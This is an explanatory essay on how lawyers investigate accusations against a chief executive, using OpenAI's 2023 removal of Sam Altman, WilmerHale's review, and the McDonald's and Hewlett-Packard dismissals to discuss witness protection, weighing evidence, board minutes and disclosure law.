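Lawyers usually read the main documents before they interview anyone, so they can ask about particular messages and notice when an answer doesn't match the documents. They begin each interview with a warning named after the US Supreme Court case *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981). Many American employees have heard one. Nearly half of US public companies hired outside lawyers for at least one internal investigation in 2008 alone, according to Michels (2010).

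Accountants for Upjohn, a drug maker, discovered that a foreign subsidiary had paid foreign officials to win business. The company's lawyers questioned 86 people, and the tax authorities then demanded the questionnaires and interview notes. A lower court had held that attorney-client privilege covered only the senior people who directed the company's response to legal advice. The Supreme Court disagreed, because junior and middle managers often have the facts that lawyers need. Its ruling protected what employees had told the lawyers, but the government could still question them about the facts and had already interviewed about 25 of them.

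Lawyers developed the warning after the justices ruled, because an employee who mistook the company's lawyer for her own might later try to stop the company from disclosing what she had said. *Upjohn Warnings* (2009), by the American Bar Association's WCCC Working Group, sets out a model version in which the lawyer tells the witness that he represents only the company. Privilege protects their conversation but belongs to the company, which alone can decide to disclose it to others, including government agencies, and need not notify the witness first. The witness may discuss the facts with other people, but may discuss the interview only with her own lawyer.

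Some companies have demanded more secrecy than that. KBR, an engineering contractor, had witnesses sign a document warning that they could be fired for discussing the interview or its subject without approval from the company's lawyers. The Securities and Exchange Commission thought this might stop people from reporting wrongdoing. KBR paid a $130,000 penalty without admitting wrongdoing, according to Bloomberg Law's *Keep This Between Us—and the Government*.

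The warning is fair to witnesses, but it also gives them a reason to be guarded. The working group worried that asking witnesses to sign a written version could make them less willing to share information. The ABA Criminal Justice Section Newsletter (2007) advised lawyers to assume that the company would eventually waive its privilege and hand their work to the government.

Witnesses in a review of a chief executive have a more immediate worry, that the executive will learn what they said. Anyone who spoke to WilmerHale about Altman in January 2024 was talking to lawyers hired by directors of the company he ran, and he rejoined its board two months later. A committee can keep its interview notes from the chief executive, but an employee cannot check that it has done so or sue to enforce it.

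The working group noted that most companies' policies let them discipline or dismiss staff who refuse to cooperate, so current employees generally attend interviews. It is harder to get them to talk freely, because a witness who falsely tells a law firm that she can't remember risks very little, whereas lying in court risks a conviction for perjury. However, prosecutors may treat a lie to the company's lawyers as an offence if the company later passes the interview on to the government.

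Witnesses may speak more openly if they have their own lawyers, and the working group suggested that companies consider hiring separate counsel for employees. But a witness may doubt the loyalty of a lawyer hired by the company. Sutskever testified that OpenAI was probably paying for the lawyers at his deposition, saying he did not know who else would be.

### People who have left

Former employees are often the best witnesses against a chief executive because he no longer decides their pay. But the company cannot dismiss them for refusing an interview, and some have signed agreements not to criticise it. Their interviews are also less certain to be covered by attorney-client privilege. In Upjohn Co. v. United States, seven of the people the company's lawyers questioned had already left, and the Supreme Court declined to decide whether their interviews were protected.

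OpenAI used to ask departing staff to promise never to disparage the company, and those who refused stood to lose equity they had already earned. After this caused controversy in May 2024, OpenAI promised former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity. It also dropped the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and released former staff from it, unless the company had also promised not to disparage them. Senior people are the most likely to negotiate such a mutual promise, so the exception may have left some of the best-informed witnesses bound by the clause.

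The change came too late for WilmerHale's review. Such an agreement probably did not bar former employees from answering questions from lawyers working for OpenAI, because the company could hardly object to interviews its own directors had requested. But someone with most of their savings in OpenAI equity would have had good reason to get written assurance first. OpenAI has not said whether it offered former staff that assurance, or how many of them the lawyers approached.

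California has since restricted such agreements, though only for some kinds of information. SB 53, a law on advanced AI in force since January 2026, bars the developers it covers from silencing or punishing employees who report dangers, if their job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken SB 53. They can report to the state attorney general, federal authorities, their superiors or a colleague with the authority to investigate. The largest developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel and brief their officers and directors on the reports every quarter, excluding any officer or director accused in a report.

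The last provision would help a board that wanted to hear about its chief executive without his knowledge. The others would be less useful in a review of whether an executive had been candid. One of the law's rules forbids materially false or misleading public statements about catastrophic risk, so a safety researcher could report one. An executive who misled only his directors, about his investments or a colleague's opinion, would usually not break that rule. The law does not list a board's outside lawyers among the people staff can report to, and its protection is written for employees, so people who have already left are in a weaker position. Other whistleblower laws may cover some of these cases, but a witness would need a lawyer to find out which.

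### Putting the allegations to the executive

Once the lawyers know what the witnesses allege, they should give the executive the specific allegations, with dates and quotations, and let him answer. He may have a document that nobody else thought to look for, or know someone who was in the room. The lawyers normally leave this interview until late, because if they show him everything on the first day, he can fit his story to the evidence. They return to him if his answers raise new questions.

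A sitting chief executive is the one witness over whom a board has real power, since it can dismiss him for refusing to answer. But it cannot put him under oath, and it cannot let his lawyer question his accusers in front of the people deciding the case, as a trial would.

Treating an accused leader fairly can expose a witness. A leader accused of ignoring a warning would need to know which warning in order to answer the charge, and if only one person on the safety team emailed the leader that day, the date alone would identify the sender. Lawyers can reduce the problem by relying on documents that the leader could have received from several people. Where only one person saw what happened, they may have to choose between withholding details the leader needs to answer the charge and losing the witness's cooperation for good.

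OpenAI's former directors skipped this step. WilmerHale presumably did not, because it interviewed OpenAI executives and could hardly have left out Altman. It is not known whether the firm went through Sutskever's memo with him example by example.

### What Sutskever's memo contained

The memo began by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. Sutskever had already told the independent directors this, and one of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked whether he had screenshots. Sutskever testified that he had been careful and wanted to put together a picture from many small pieces of evidence. He said most or all of the screenshots came from Murati.

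OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, asked him where particular claims had come from and what he had done to check them.

| Allegation in the memo | Sutskever's source | What he had checked |
|---|---|---|
| Altman lied to Murati about what Jason Kwon, another executive, thought about a safety review | Murati and her screenshots | He had not asked Kwon, and did not know whether the model, GPT-4 Turbo, went through the review |
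| Y Combinator pushed Altman out for similar behaviour | Murati, relaying a conversation with Brad Lightcap, another executive | He had not asked Lightcap |
| Altman retaliated subtly after Murati gave him critical feedback | Largely material from Murati | He had not asked Diane Yoon, who attended meetings between the two |
| Altman told him and the researcher Jakub Pachocki conflicting things about how the company would be run | At least partly his own dealings with Altman | Eddy did not ask |

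The claim about Y Combinator had passed through at least two people before it reached the directors. Paul Graham, who co-founded the incubator, has publicly denied that it fired Altman and says it asked him to choose between running Y Combinator and running OpenAI. The directors could have got Graham's account by phoning him. Murati was also the only source for a claim about how Brockman had left an earlier job, and Sutskever had not asked Brockman about it.

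Some of the material was not about lying. Under the heading of setting people against each other, Sutskever had described a dispute in which Dario Amodei, then a senior researcher at OpenAI, wanted to run all of its research and have Brockman fired. Sutskever said he faulted Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting these conditions. That may be poor management, but a reviewer should not count it as evidence of dishonesty.

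Sutskever had suggested in several places that the directors might want to talk to certain people, including Bob McGrew and Nick Ryder. He did not know whether anyone had, and he had not discussed it with the other directors. To his knowledge, none of them had spoken to Peter Welinder, whom he had listed as a witness. When asked why he had not approached the people he named, he said "It didn't occur to me". Other directors might have made calls he never heard about, but WilmerHale also concluded that the board acted without a full inquiry.

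Sutskever said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this". He did not disown the memo and, when Eddy asked, said he had learned no facts that changed his view. He still thought second-hand knowledge was useful as "an invitation for further investigation". That is about right. The memo gave the directors a good list of leads, but they treated it as the result of an investigation.

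None of this makes the allegations false. Murati's sworn testimony about a safety review, which Dupré reported, seems to concern the same episode as the memo's claim about Kwon. That testimony is stronger evidence because it is first-hand rather than second-hand, though it still comes from Murati. Kwon's account and the safety board's records would be the best check on it.

Sutskever had motives both for accusing Altman and for going easy on him. He had considered Altman's removal for at least a year and had been waiting for a board on which most directors were not obviously friendly with Altman. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) described him as having spent that year collecting evidence. That sounds more like a campaign than his deposition does, in which he said he had gathered the screenshots because the directors asked. He now runs a rival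 company, but he also has a stake in OpenAI that he valued at about $7 billion in May 2026. The Logic's *Court in Musk suit orders Sutskever to disclose OpenAI stake* reported that Musk's lawyers argued this stake might influence his testimony. If it did, it gave him a reason to favour OpenAI and its chief executive, but he repeated his accusation at the trial.

### Five reports or one

When witnesses disagree, reviewers look for documents from the time, ask who had a reason to lie, and see whose story has changed. They also count how many people support each version, but a memo like Sutskever's can make that count misleading.

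In this example, which uses invented numbers, a reviewer starts out thinking there is a 20 per cent chance that an executive habitually misleads people. The reviewer then receives five reports of misleading behaviour, each three times as likely to turn up if the habit exists as if it doesn't. If the reports are independent, each one triples the odds, which start at 1 to 4, and together they raise the chance to about 98 per cent. If all five repeat one person's story, they count as a single report and raise the chance to only about 43 per cent.

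| Independent sources behind the five reports | Odds that the pattern exists | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 to 4 | 43% |
| 2 | 9 to 4 | 69% |
| 3 | 27 to 4 | 87% |
| 4 | 81 to 4 | 95% |
| 5 | 243 to 4 | 98% |

The second source raises the probability more than any other, by 26 percentage points, so a reviewer's time is often best spent finding one more person who saw something first-hand. Evidence in the executive's favour lowers the probability by the same reasoning. If there are two independent sources and the reviewer then finds a message that is three times as likely to exist if the executive is honest than if they are not, the probability drops from 69 per cent back to 43.

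Sources are usually only partly independent of one another. A genuine screenshot of Altman's messages shows what he wrote, whoever supplied it, so ten such screenshots can be much stronger evidence than ten of Murati's recollections. But Murati chose which screenshots to pass on, and a reviewer would want to see the messages she left out.

The complaints about Altman also come from more than one person. Click2Houston's *In a trial pitting him against Elon Musk* (2026) reports Toner's testimony that the removal partly began when Sutskever came to her with his concerns. He had taken much of his evidence from Murati, so the three accounts are not fully independent. But Sutskever had his own experience of Altman's conflicting promises, and Toner had hers of learning about ChatGPT from Twitter. At least three people therefore had something first-hand to report, which is considerably stronger evidence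 than one person's account. That doesn't mean the answer is 87 per cent, since nobody knows the right starting figure for Altman or how much each incident should count.

### Applying the standard of proof

Most private reviewers ask whether a fact is more likely than not, the usual standard in American civil courts. In the example, 98 per cent easily meets that standard and 43 per cent does not, so a reviewer who miscounts the sources can reach the wrong finding even after judging every witness correctly. Some reviewers want stronger evidence before they call someone a liar. That is reasonable, but they should decide it before they know which way the evidence points. OpenAI has never said what standard WilmerHale used.

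A court may apply the same standard of proof, but it tests the evidence more thoroughly first. Judges exclude much second-hand testimony, while a law firm can consider all of it. Jurors also watch each side question the other's witnesses. Gonzalez Rogers said that Musk's case turned partly on "whether a jury believes the people who will testify", as quoted in Sources' *20 revelations from Elon Musk's lawsuit*. The weak points in Sutskever's memo emerged because a lawyer for the other side went through it page by page. A private firm has to arrange such challenges itself, for example by assigning one lawyer to attack the accusers' evidence and another to attack the executive's.

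### What WilmerHale's figures show

WilmerHale conducted dozens of interviews and reviewed more than 30,000 documents in three months, or about 330 documents a day including weekends. This was a serious effort, and far more than the old directors appear to have made. The firm also reached people on both sides of the dispute, including former directors and their advisers.

The totals show much less about the quality of the evidence. A document might be a one-word reply or a 52-page memo, and "dozens" of interviews could mean 30 or 90. OpenAI said that "many" employees cooperated, but not how many declined or whether any of those were important. It has not said whether the lawyers searched private phones, recovered deleted messages or gave former staff any protection. Whether the lawyers interviewed Kwon, Lightcap and Yoon would be a better test than any total. Sutskever had given the board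 their names, but the old directors apparently failed to interview them. If the lawyers also failed to, another 30,000 documents might not have made up for it.

Sutskever testified that lawyers for the special committee had interviewed him, though he no longer remembered the name of their firm. He said he knew of no reason to doubt Taylor's or Summers's independence. When Eddy asked whether he questioned the integrity of the investigation, he said he had been too removed from it to judge.

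## Reaching findings when the board has not recorded its reasons

A reviewer has to weigh the evidence about an executive and also explain why the directors acted, but directors who dismiss a chief executive often write down very little. If the minutes are brief, the reviewer has to reconstruct the board's reasons from messages, drafts and the memories of people who have since had to defend themselves.

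### Why boards keep quiet

Directors don't need a reason to dismiss a chief executive, so they break no rule by not giving one. Their lawyers tend to advise against giving reasons, because the executive can dispute any that are published.

Directors who accuse an executive in writing risk being sued for defamation, which is a false statement of fact that damages someone's reputation. In American courts, a famous executive would probably have to prove actual malice, meaning that the directors knew the accusation was false or had serious doubts about it. That is hard to prove if the directors believed what they wrote, but the executive's lawyers could still demand their messages, and the case might last for years. OpenAI's board said its chief executive was "not consistently candid", which was damaging enough to invite a lawsuit but gave employees no example to judge.

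Severance terms also discourage boards from explaining a dismissal. To dismiss someone for cause, a company has to rely on a ground in the employment contract and may have to prove it in court. Dismissal without cause usually costs more but ends the matter sooner. The two sides often promise not to criticise each other and negotiate the wording of the announcement that a reviewer later reads.

Directors may also want to protect whoever complained, and to avoid waiving privilege by publishing reasons that came out of legal advice.

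### What a listed company has to disclose

Securities law generally doesn't require a listed company to say why its chief executive left. Under Item 5.02 of Form 8-K, the company has four business days to report the departure and its date to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Nvidia filed this notice when Huang resigned.

The rule is stricter for directors. If a director resigns because of a disagreement with the company over its operations, policies or practices, and an executive officer knows of it, the company must describe the disagreement. It must also explain the circumstances if shareholders remove a director for cause. In 2006, the venture capitalist Tom Perkins quit Hewlett-Packard's board in anger over an investigation into boardroom leaks. The company reported his resignation without the reason because it considered his quarrel to be with the chairman, not the company.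 The SEC rejected that reasoning in a 2007 order, which Hewlett-Packard accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

This part of the rule applied to Huang because he gave up his seat on Nvidia's board along with his job. Nvidia's filing gave no reason, which implies that the company saw no disagreement of the kind it would have to describe. A company can leave a breach of its code of conduct out of this notice, because a breach is not a disagreement about policy.

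A company that gives a reason risks being sued by investors if the reason is incomplete. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that investors can sue over half-truths under one of the main antifraud rules, but not over pure silence. A cautious lawyer will therefore prefer an announcement with no explanation to one with an incomplete explanation. OpenAI was a private company in 2023 and did not have to file a Form 8-K.

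### How OpenAI's former directors explained their silence

In her first account, given within three weeks of the removal, Toner told The Wall Street Journal that the problem was trust, not AI safety, but she declined to discuss specifics, according to Fortune. She also said an OpenAI lawyer had told her she would breach her duties as a director if she did not resign at once, since the removal might bring down the company. She called this an intimidation tactic. The threat gave her a good reason to be careful in public, but it came after the board had published its accusation without examples.

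In 2025, Keach Hagey reported a fuller explanation in The Wall Street Journal. *OpenAI #12*, thezvi's commentary on Hagey's article, says the directors had kept quiet largely to protect Murati, who had supplied much of their evidence. They were counting on her support as interim chief executive, yet they had not told her why they had dismissed Altman.

Protecting Murati explains only part of the silence. It was a reason to withhold her screenshots, but the outside directors knew firsthand that nobody had warned them about ChatGPT's launch, and they could have said so without exposing anyone. thezvi also pointed out that protecting a source is no reason to keep the source herself uninformed.

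In her May 2024 interview, Toner said the directors had told almost no one but their lawyers about their plan before the vote because they expected Altman to do everything he could to undermine them if he found out. They no longer needed secrecy once Altman knew he was out, and their failure to explain themselves then did them far more harm than their silence before the vote.

### What a reviewer can still find out

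If no minutes record the board's reasons, the reviewer can ask each director separately for theirs, before they hear one another's answers, and then search the files for where each reason first appears. A reason that a director put in a message two weeks before the vote probably influenced it, while one that appears only after the public backlash deserves less weight, though it may be sincere. The reviewer should also expect the directors' reasons to differ, because board members can support the same decision without agreeing on why.

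The investigating lawyers can usually also establish what the directors had read. Emails show when a memo reached them, and follow-up questions show whether anyone studied it. Calendars and call logs show how often the directors met, whether they took legal advice and whether they spoke to the executive.

The evidence about OpenAI is fairly good on these points. Sutskever's memos predate the removal. In a deposition passage that thezvi quotes in *OpenAI*, he was asked whether the "consistent pattern of lying" he had described was clearly his view at the time, and he replied "Correct". McCauley testified that the directors had "buckets of concerns", which Piedmont Exedra listed as resistance to oversight, lies, and worries that senior leaders had expressed. Her list resembles Toner's, although by 2026 both women had spent more than two years in which they could settle on an account.

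None of this establishes that the directors were right. Finding that the board believed Altman had lied takes different evidence from finding that he did lie. One example is the alleged attempt to remove Toner from the board. According to thezvi, Hagey reported that Altman told Sutskever that McCauley wanted Toner to leave because of an article Toner had written, and that McCauley had said no such thing. The directors compared notes and concluded that Altman had lied.

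A reviewer could confirm in an afternoon that the directors compared notes. To confirm that Altman lied, the reviewer would have to establish what McCauley had said to him, what he then told Sutskever, and whether he meant to mislead Sutskever. McCauley can say what she told Altman, but unless Altman made the claim to Sutskever in writing, the reviewer would have to weigh one man's memory against the other's. Altman's intention would have to be inferred. A person familiar with Altman's views told The New Yorker in December 2023 that he had been "ham-fisted" in trying to get a director removed but had not tried to manipulate the board. If so, the directors could have sincerely mistaken a clumsy exaggeration for a lie.

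For some purposes, it is enough to know what the directors believed. A court deciding whether they abused their power would ask whether they acted in good faith and on reasonable information, and would not require them to have been correct. But employees deciding whether to trust their chief executive need to know what he did.

### WilmerHale's findings

OpenAI published WilmerHale's findings in March 2024 as a few paragraphs of summary. Almost all of them are about the directors.

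| Finding | What it concerns | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A breakdown in trust led to the removal | The relationship | Whether Altman deserved the distrust |
| The board's public post "accurately recounted" its decision and rationales | The directors' reasons | Whether Altman had in fact lacked candour |
| The directors expected to ease management problems and did not foresee the turmoil | The directors' expectations | How serious the problems were, and who caused them |
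| The decision did not arise from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, finances, or statements to investors, customers or partners | The directors' reasons | Whether there were problems in any of those areas |
| They acted quickly, without warning key stakeholders, making a full inquiry or hearing Altman's answers | The board's process | What a full inquiry would have found |
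| They acted within their "broad discretion" | The board's powers | Whether they used those powers well |
| Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal" | Altman's conduct | What the conduct was, and whether it justified removal |

#### The accuracy of the public statement

The board's post of 17 November 2023 accused Altman of a lack of candour and said that the board "no longer has confidence in his ability to continue leading OpenAI", as quoted in *OpenAI’s ex-chairman accuses board of going rogue in firing Altman* (O'Brien, 2023). WilmerHale concluded that the post accurately described what the directors had decided and why. That conclusion does not establish whether the accusation was true.

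The finding is still useful. WilmerHale had access to the directors and their messages, and it concluded that the board's stated concern about candour was its real reason for acting. Many people had suspected in 2023 that this concern was cover for something else, such as a secret technical breakthrough or a campaign to slow OpenAI down.

The opening of the post attributed the decision to a "deliberative review process", but WilmerHale found that there had been no full inquiry. Both can be true if the directors deliberated at length over material they had not checked, which is consistent with what Sutskever later said about his memo. But an employee who read the post in 2023 would probably have imagined a more thorough review.

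#### Safety and the board's motives

OpenAI's former directors and its new board agree more about why Sam Altman was removed than their public dispute suggests. Three months before WilmerHale ruled out safety as the reason, Helen Toner, one of the former directors, had done the same.

The finding is narrower than it may seem. It rules out concern about "product safety or security", meaning worry that OpenAI's products were dangerous or insecure. A director who thought Altman had misinformed the board about the company's safety procedures might have had no opinion on the products. That complaint would concern his honesty, and WilmerHale's finding would cover it under loss of trust. The list of things that did not drive the decision includes statements to investors, customers and business partners, but omits statements to directors, which were what the old board had complained about.

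Taylor relied on this finding in May 2024, just after Toner said on a podcast that Altman had spent years withholding information and "in some cases outright lying to the board", as Fortune reported. Fox Business' *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was ousted last November* carried a statement in which Taylor said he was disappointed that she kept returning to these issues. He repeated WilmerHale's list of what had not motivated the board, and added that more than 95 per cent of employees had asked for Altman's reinstatement. All of that could be true even if Altman had lied to the board. If Taylor knew that WilmerHale had examined the alleged lies and found none, saying so would have answered Toner far better, though he may have wanted to avoid releasing privileged findings.

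#### Expectations and haste

The directors' failure to foresee the turmoil seems less strange given how much they relied on Murati, who later helped lead the effort to bring Altman back. In testimony reported by Robertson and Lopatto, she said the board "had not followed a process that could be trusted" and had not been open about its reasons.

WilmerHale's criticism of the process matches hers, and no former director has seriously disputed the basic facts. The criticism is a fair reason to doubt the old board's conclusion, because people who have not heard the other side make more mistakes, but it does not show that the board made one here.

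### Two readings of "did not mandate removal"

The last two findings, that the old board was entitled to remove Altman and that his conduct did not mandate removal, are compatible. Most board decisions are neither forbidden nor compulsory, and WilmerHale treated this as one of them. The directors could lawfully have kept him or dismissed him. Neither finding establishes which they should have done, and so whether the dismissal was *justified*.

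The difficulty is the word "mandate", which strictly means "require". Very little conduct requires a board to dismiss a chief executive. It must do so if a court or regulator has banned him from running a company, or if keeping him would be so reckless that the directors would breach their own duties. Otherwise, it can reprimand him, cut his pay or take away some of his powers instead, even if he has lied to it. On the strict reading, Altman's conduct might have been anything from blameless to bad enough that many boards would have dismissed him.

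People also use "mandate" more loosely, to mean "warrant". On that reading, WilmerHale judged Altman's conduct not serious enough to justify removing him. That would be a judgement in his favour, and a reader who saw the finding beside the board's declaration of full confidence could easily take it that way. Some readers have also inferred that WilmerHale found no deliberate lies to the board, because such lies would surely mandate removal. That inference works only if lying makes dismissal compulsory, and American law has no general rule that it does.

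The strict reading is more likely. Lawyers wrote or approved these sentences, and they know the difference between "required" and "justified". If WilmerHale had concluded that the removal was unjustified, the committee would have had a strong incentive to publish that, because it would have ended the argument in Altman's favour. The committee might have held back to spare the former directors or avoid a fight with them, but it criticised their conduct elsewhere in the summary.

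Other evidence suggests that the investigation did not find proof of serious, deliberate deception. Taylor and Summers heard the detailed findings and declared their confidence in Altman "with knowledge" of them. They had strong reasons to keep him, but as prominent people they would have taken a large personal risk by doing this if their lawyers had just shown them such proof. Most likely, the investigation found enough wrong for a reasonable board to consider dismissing him, but enough doubt or mitigation for another to decide against it.

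OpenAI's summary of the findings attributes the removal to a loss of trust, a neutral phrase because either party could be at fault. Toner and McCauley evidently thought the matter was worse. In a joint statement after the summary appeared, they said they had told the investigators that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable", terms the summary does not use.

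Suppose lawyers reported that Joan Keller's directors had lost trust in her, had announced their real reasons, had no concern about the model itself, and had acted hastily but within their powers. All of this would be true whether she had read the safety team's email and lied about it or had misread it. Only a finding about Keller herself could show which she had done, and "her conduct did not mandate removal" would do so only on the loose reading.

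Perhaps three more sentences would have made the summary clearer. Without naming a witness or describing an incident, WilmerHale could have reported whether Altman made materially false or incomplete statements to the board, whether he knew they were false or incomplete, and whether a reasonable board could have dismissed him for making them.

### McDonald's and the evidence nobody had looked for

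McDonald's gave a true but incomplete reason when it dismissed its chief executive, Steve Easterbrook, in November 2019. The company announced that he had broken its policy and shown poor judgement in a recent consensual relationship with an employee. Outside lawyers had looked into the relationship, which he said consisted of messages and video calls. He told them there had been no other such relationships.

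The board then classified the dismissal as without cause, so Easterbrook kept share awards he would otherwise have lost, in a package that outsiders valued at roughly $40 million. The directors got a quick departure and avoided a dispute over whether the relationship met the contract's definition of cause.

In July 2020 an anonymous tip alleged a relationship with a second employee. This time the investigators searched the company's email servers. According to the complaint McDonald's filed in Delaware the following month, they found dozens of nude or sexually explicit photographs and videos of women, some of them employees, which Easterbrook had sent from his work account to a personal one. The company alleged that he had had sexual relationships with three employees in the year before his dismissal, and had approved a share grant worth hundreds of thousands of dollars for one of them. It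 also alleged that he had deleted the emails from the phone the first investigators had examined, without realising that copies remained on the server.

Easterbrook argued that McDonald's could not claim to have been deceived about emails that were on its own computers. The judge allowed the case to proceed. The argument was a weak excuse for a man accused of lying, but it was a fair criticism of the first investigation. The lawyers had asked him about other relationships and checked his phone, but they had not searched the company's computers, where he could not delete the emails.

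The two sides settled in December 2021. Easterbrook apologised and returned cash and shares that the company valued at more than $105 million. This was much more than the original estimate, mainly because McDonald's shares had risen in the meantime. The figure is based on 2021 prices, so it doesn't show how much the board thought it was paying him in 2019.

In January 2023 the SEC found that Easterbrook had misled investors by concealing the extent of his misconduct from the company. He accepted a $400,000 penalty and a five-year ban on serving as an officer or director of a public company. The SEC also faulted McDonald's. The company had disclosed that the dismissal was without cause, but not that its directors had used their discretion to treat it that way, which let him keep the shares. McDonald's paid no penalty, in part because it had cooperated and recovered the money. Neither party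 admitted or denied the findings. Two commissioners, Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda, objected to the charge against the company because they thought it stretched the rules on disclosing executive pay.

The case has two lessons for anyone reconstructing a board's reasons. First, "without cause" describes the terms of a departure, and a reviewer should not read it as a finding that the executive did nothing wrong. Second, a board's stated reason can be sincere and still cover only a small part of the truth. The directors in 2019 acted on what they had found, so confirming that their announcement matched their beliefs would not have uncovered the rest.

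### Hewlett-Packard and Mark Hurd

Hewlett-Packard's board told the public more when its chief executive, Mark Hurd, resigned in August 2010. A former contractor, Jodie Fisher, had accused him of sexual harassment, which he denied, and the two settled privately. The company announced that an investigation had found breaches of its standards of business conduct, including inaccurate expense reports, but no breach of its harassment policy. Hurd left with more than $12 million in cash, plus shares.

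This was much clearer than OpenAI's statement because it separated the charge that had failed from the one that had succeeded, but it did not end the argument. The disputed expenses were small compared with the cost of losing a successful chief executive, and Oracle's Larry Ellison, a friend of Hurd's, publicly ridiculed the board before hiring him. The New York Times columnist Joe Nocera suspected that the directors had lost faith in Hurd for wider reasons and that the expenses gave them an opportunity to dismiss him. A reviewer would need to ask the directors whether the same expense reports would have led them to dismiss a chief executive they trusted. If not, the reports were accurate evidence of misconduct but did not fully explain the decision.

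### How researchers infer reasons

Scholars who study dismissals have to classify thousands of departures for which boards gave no clear reasons. An older method, which the finance professor Robert Parrino used in 1997, starts with press reports that a chief executive was forced out. It then treats many other departures before the age of 60 as forced, unless the person died, fell ill or took another job. The rule is easy to apply, but it misclassifies a rich founder who chooses to retire at 55.

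Gentry, Harrison, Quigley and Boivie (2021) built a more detailed record in *A database of CEO turnover and dismissal in S&P 1500 firms, 2000–2018*. They read company filings and news coverage to classify each departure. Involuntary departures include death, illness, dismissal for poor performance and dismissal over legal or behavioural problems. Voluntary ones include retirement and moves to another job. Other codes cover unusual cases and those with too little information.

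The coders often had to judge by indirect signs. When a chief executive retires, the announcement tends to quote them and the coverage tends to be warm. A chief executive whom the board dismisses over personal conduct usually leaves at once, and the announcement tends to mention a broken policy. By those signs, Hurd belongs among the dismissals for behaviour, even though he formally resigned.

Huang's case shows how much the classification of a departure depends on what a company chooses to release. On 12 November 2026, a coder would have had an immediate resignation, no stated reason and several press reports to go on. Five days later Jones mentioned the code of conduct, which would have made the coder much more likely to classify the case as a departure over behaviour, even though Huang had done nothing new in the meantime.

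The database records the best public explanation for each departure. It can support conclusions about how often boards dismiss people and what happens to companies afterwards, because a modest number of coding errors will not seriously distort an average over many cases. A reviewer judging one executive cannot rely on averages, but can follow the researchers in writing down the categories and the signs of each before looking at the case, which makes it harder to adjust the finding to suit the person.

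### What minutes should hold

Directors could prevent much of this guesswork with a page of notes. Good minutes of a dismissal show who attended, which documents they had read, how the executive responded, which alternatives they considered and why the majority decided as it did. If directors voted for different reasons, the minutes should show that too. Legal advice belongs in a separate passage so that the company can withhold only that part.

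If Keller's directors had questioned her before they voted, their minutes might have read:

> The directors read the safety team's March email, which approved only a trial, and Ms Keller's reply. They compared both with what she told the board the next day. The chair asked Ms Keller about the difference, and she said she had relied on the release form. Four directors did not accept this and no longer trusted her reports on safety. One wanted an outside inquiry first.

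A reviewer could check every sentence of that against the files. The entry also protects the directors, because nobody could later accuse them of inventing the reason.

Someone other than management should keep these minutes, such as an independent director or the board's own outside lawyer. A company secretary often reports to the chief executive or to a lawyer who does, and Sutskever's fear that the OpenAI directors' discussions might disappear shows how quickly directors can lose trust in ordinary record-keeping. OpenAI's summary mentions documents and interviews but no minutes of the decision to remove Altman.

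### What shareholders can see under section 220

Section 220 of Delaware's corporation law lets shareholders inspect company records if they have a proper purpose, such as investigating suspected wrongdoing. Before 2025, judges sometimes ordered companies to hand over directors' emails, especially when a board had worked informally and kept few formal records.

Delaware narrowed shareholders' right to obtain company records in March 2025. The amended law lists the records they can normally get, including board and committee minutes, records of board actions, materials directors received in connection with those actions, and questionnaires about directors' independence. Shareholders must describe their purpose and the records they want with reasonable particularity, and the records must relate specifically to that purpose.

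If a company has no minutes, a court can order it to produce their functional equivalent, such as an email in which one director summarised the decision for the others. To get anything more, a shareholder has to show a compelling need and prove that the particular records are necessary and essential by clear and convincing evidence, a much higher standard than "more likely than not".

The amendment gives boards a good reason to keep minutes, but a weaker reason to make them informative. A board may have to hand over emails if it has no minutes, but if it kept even brief, uninformative ones, it can argue that it has produced what the law requires. Shareholders' best hope in that case is the material that directors received before voting. If the directors of a listed company had acted on a memo like Sutskever's, it would be an obvious document to request.

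Shareholders may be unable to obtain an investigation report even when a written one exists. After Hurd's departure, Hewlett-Packard shareholder Ernesto Espinoza requested an interim report under section 220 that Covington & Burling had prepared for the board. He wanted to know why the directors had let Hurd leave with severance instead of dismissing him for cause. In *Espinoza v. Hewlett-Packard* (2011), the Delaware Supreme Court denied him the report because he had not shown that it was essential to answering that question.

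Nobody could have used the section as a shareholder to examine OpenAI's decision to remove Altman in 2023, because the board that made it governed a nonprofit, and nonprofits have no shareholders. An Nvidia shareholder could ask for the minutes of the meetings at which the directors accepted Huang's resignation and then reinstated him, along with the papers they had at those meetings. Those records should show whether the directors had heard anything from Wachtell before they declared themselves satisfied with Huang's candour, though the company could black out the legal advice.

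## Oral briefing, summary or published report

Once a committee knows what its lawyers found, it has to decide who else may know and in what form. The lawyers can brief the directors orally without writing a report, or write one that stays in the committee's files under attorney-client privilege. The company can also publish the whole report or a short summary in its own words. In 2017, Uber released Covington's recommendations but kept the findings private.

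| Form | What later directors can check | What staff can check | What outsiders can check | Legal exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oral briefing | Only what the people in the room remember or noted | Nothing | Nothing | Lowest, though the lawyers' interview notes still exist |
| Privileged written report | The findings, the reasons and the evidence cited | Nothing, unless it leaks | Nothing, unless it leaks | An opponent gets a complete account if the privilege fails |
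| Company summary | The published conclusions, but not their basis | Whether the conclusions fit what they saw | Whether the company's later statements match it | Possible waiver, and claims that the summary misled people |
| Full publication | Everything except the redactions | Whether the lawyers reported their evidence accurately | Whether the findings follow from the evidence | Possible waiver, defamation claims and a guide for anyone who wants to sue |

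An oral briefing lets directors interrupt, ask how sure the lawyers are about a witness, and hear blunt opinions that no partner would put on paper. But writing the findings down tests the lawyers' reasoning, because they may discover that they can't explain why they believed one witness over another.

### The report WilmerHale did not write

When OpenAI announced the result of its review in March 2024, reporters assumed that the review had produced a written report. OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024) said that the company had not published "the investigation report" and that the lawyers had submitted it that day. OpenAI's announcement mentioned a review, findings and briefings, but no written report.

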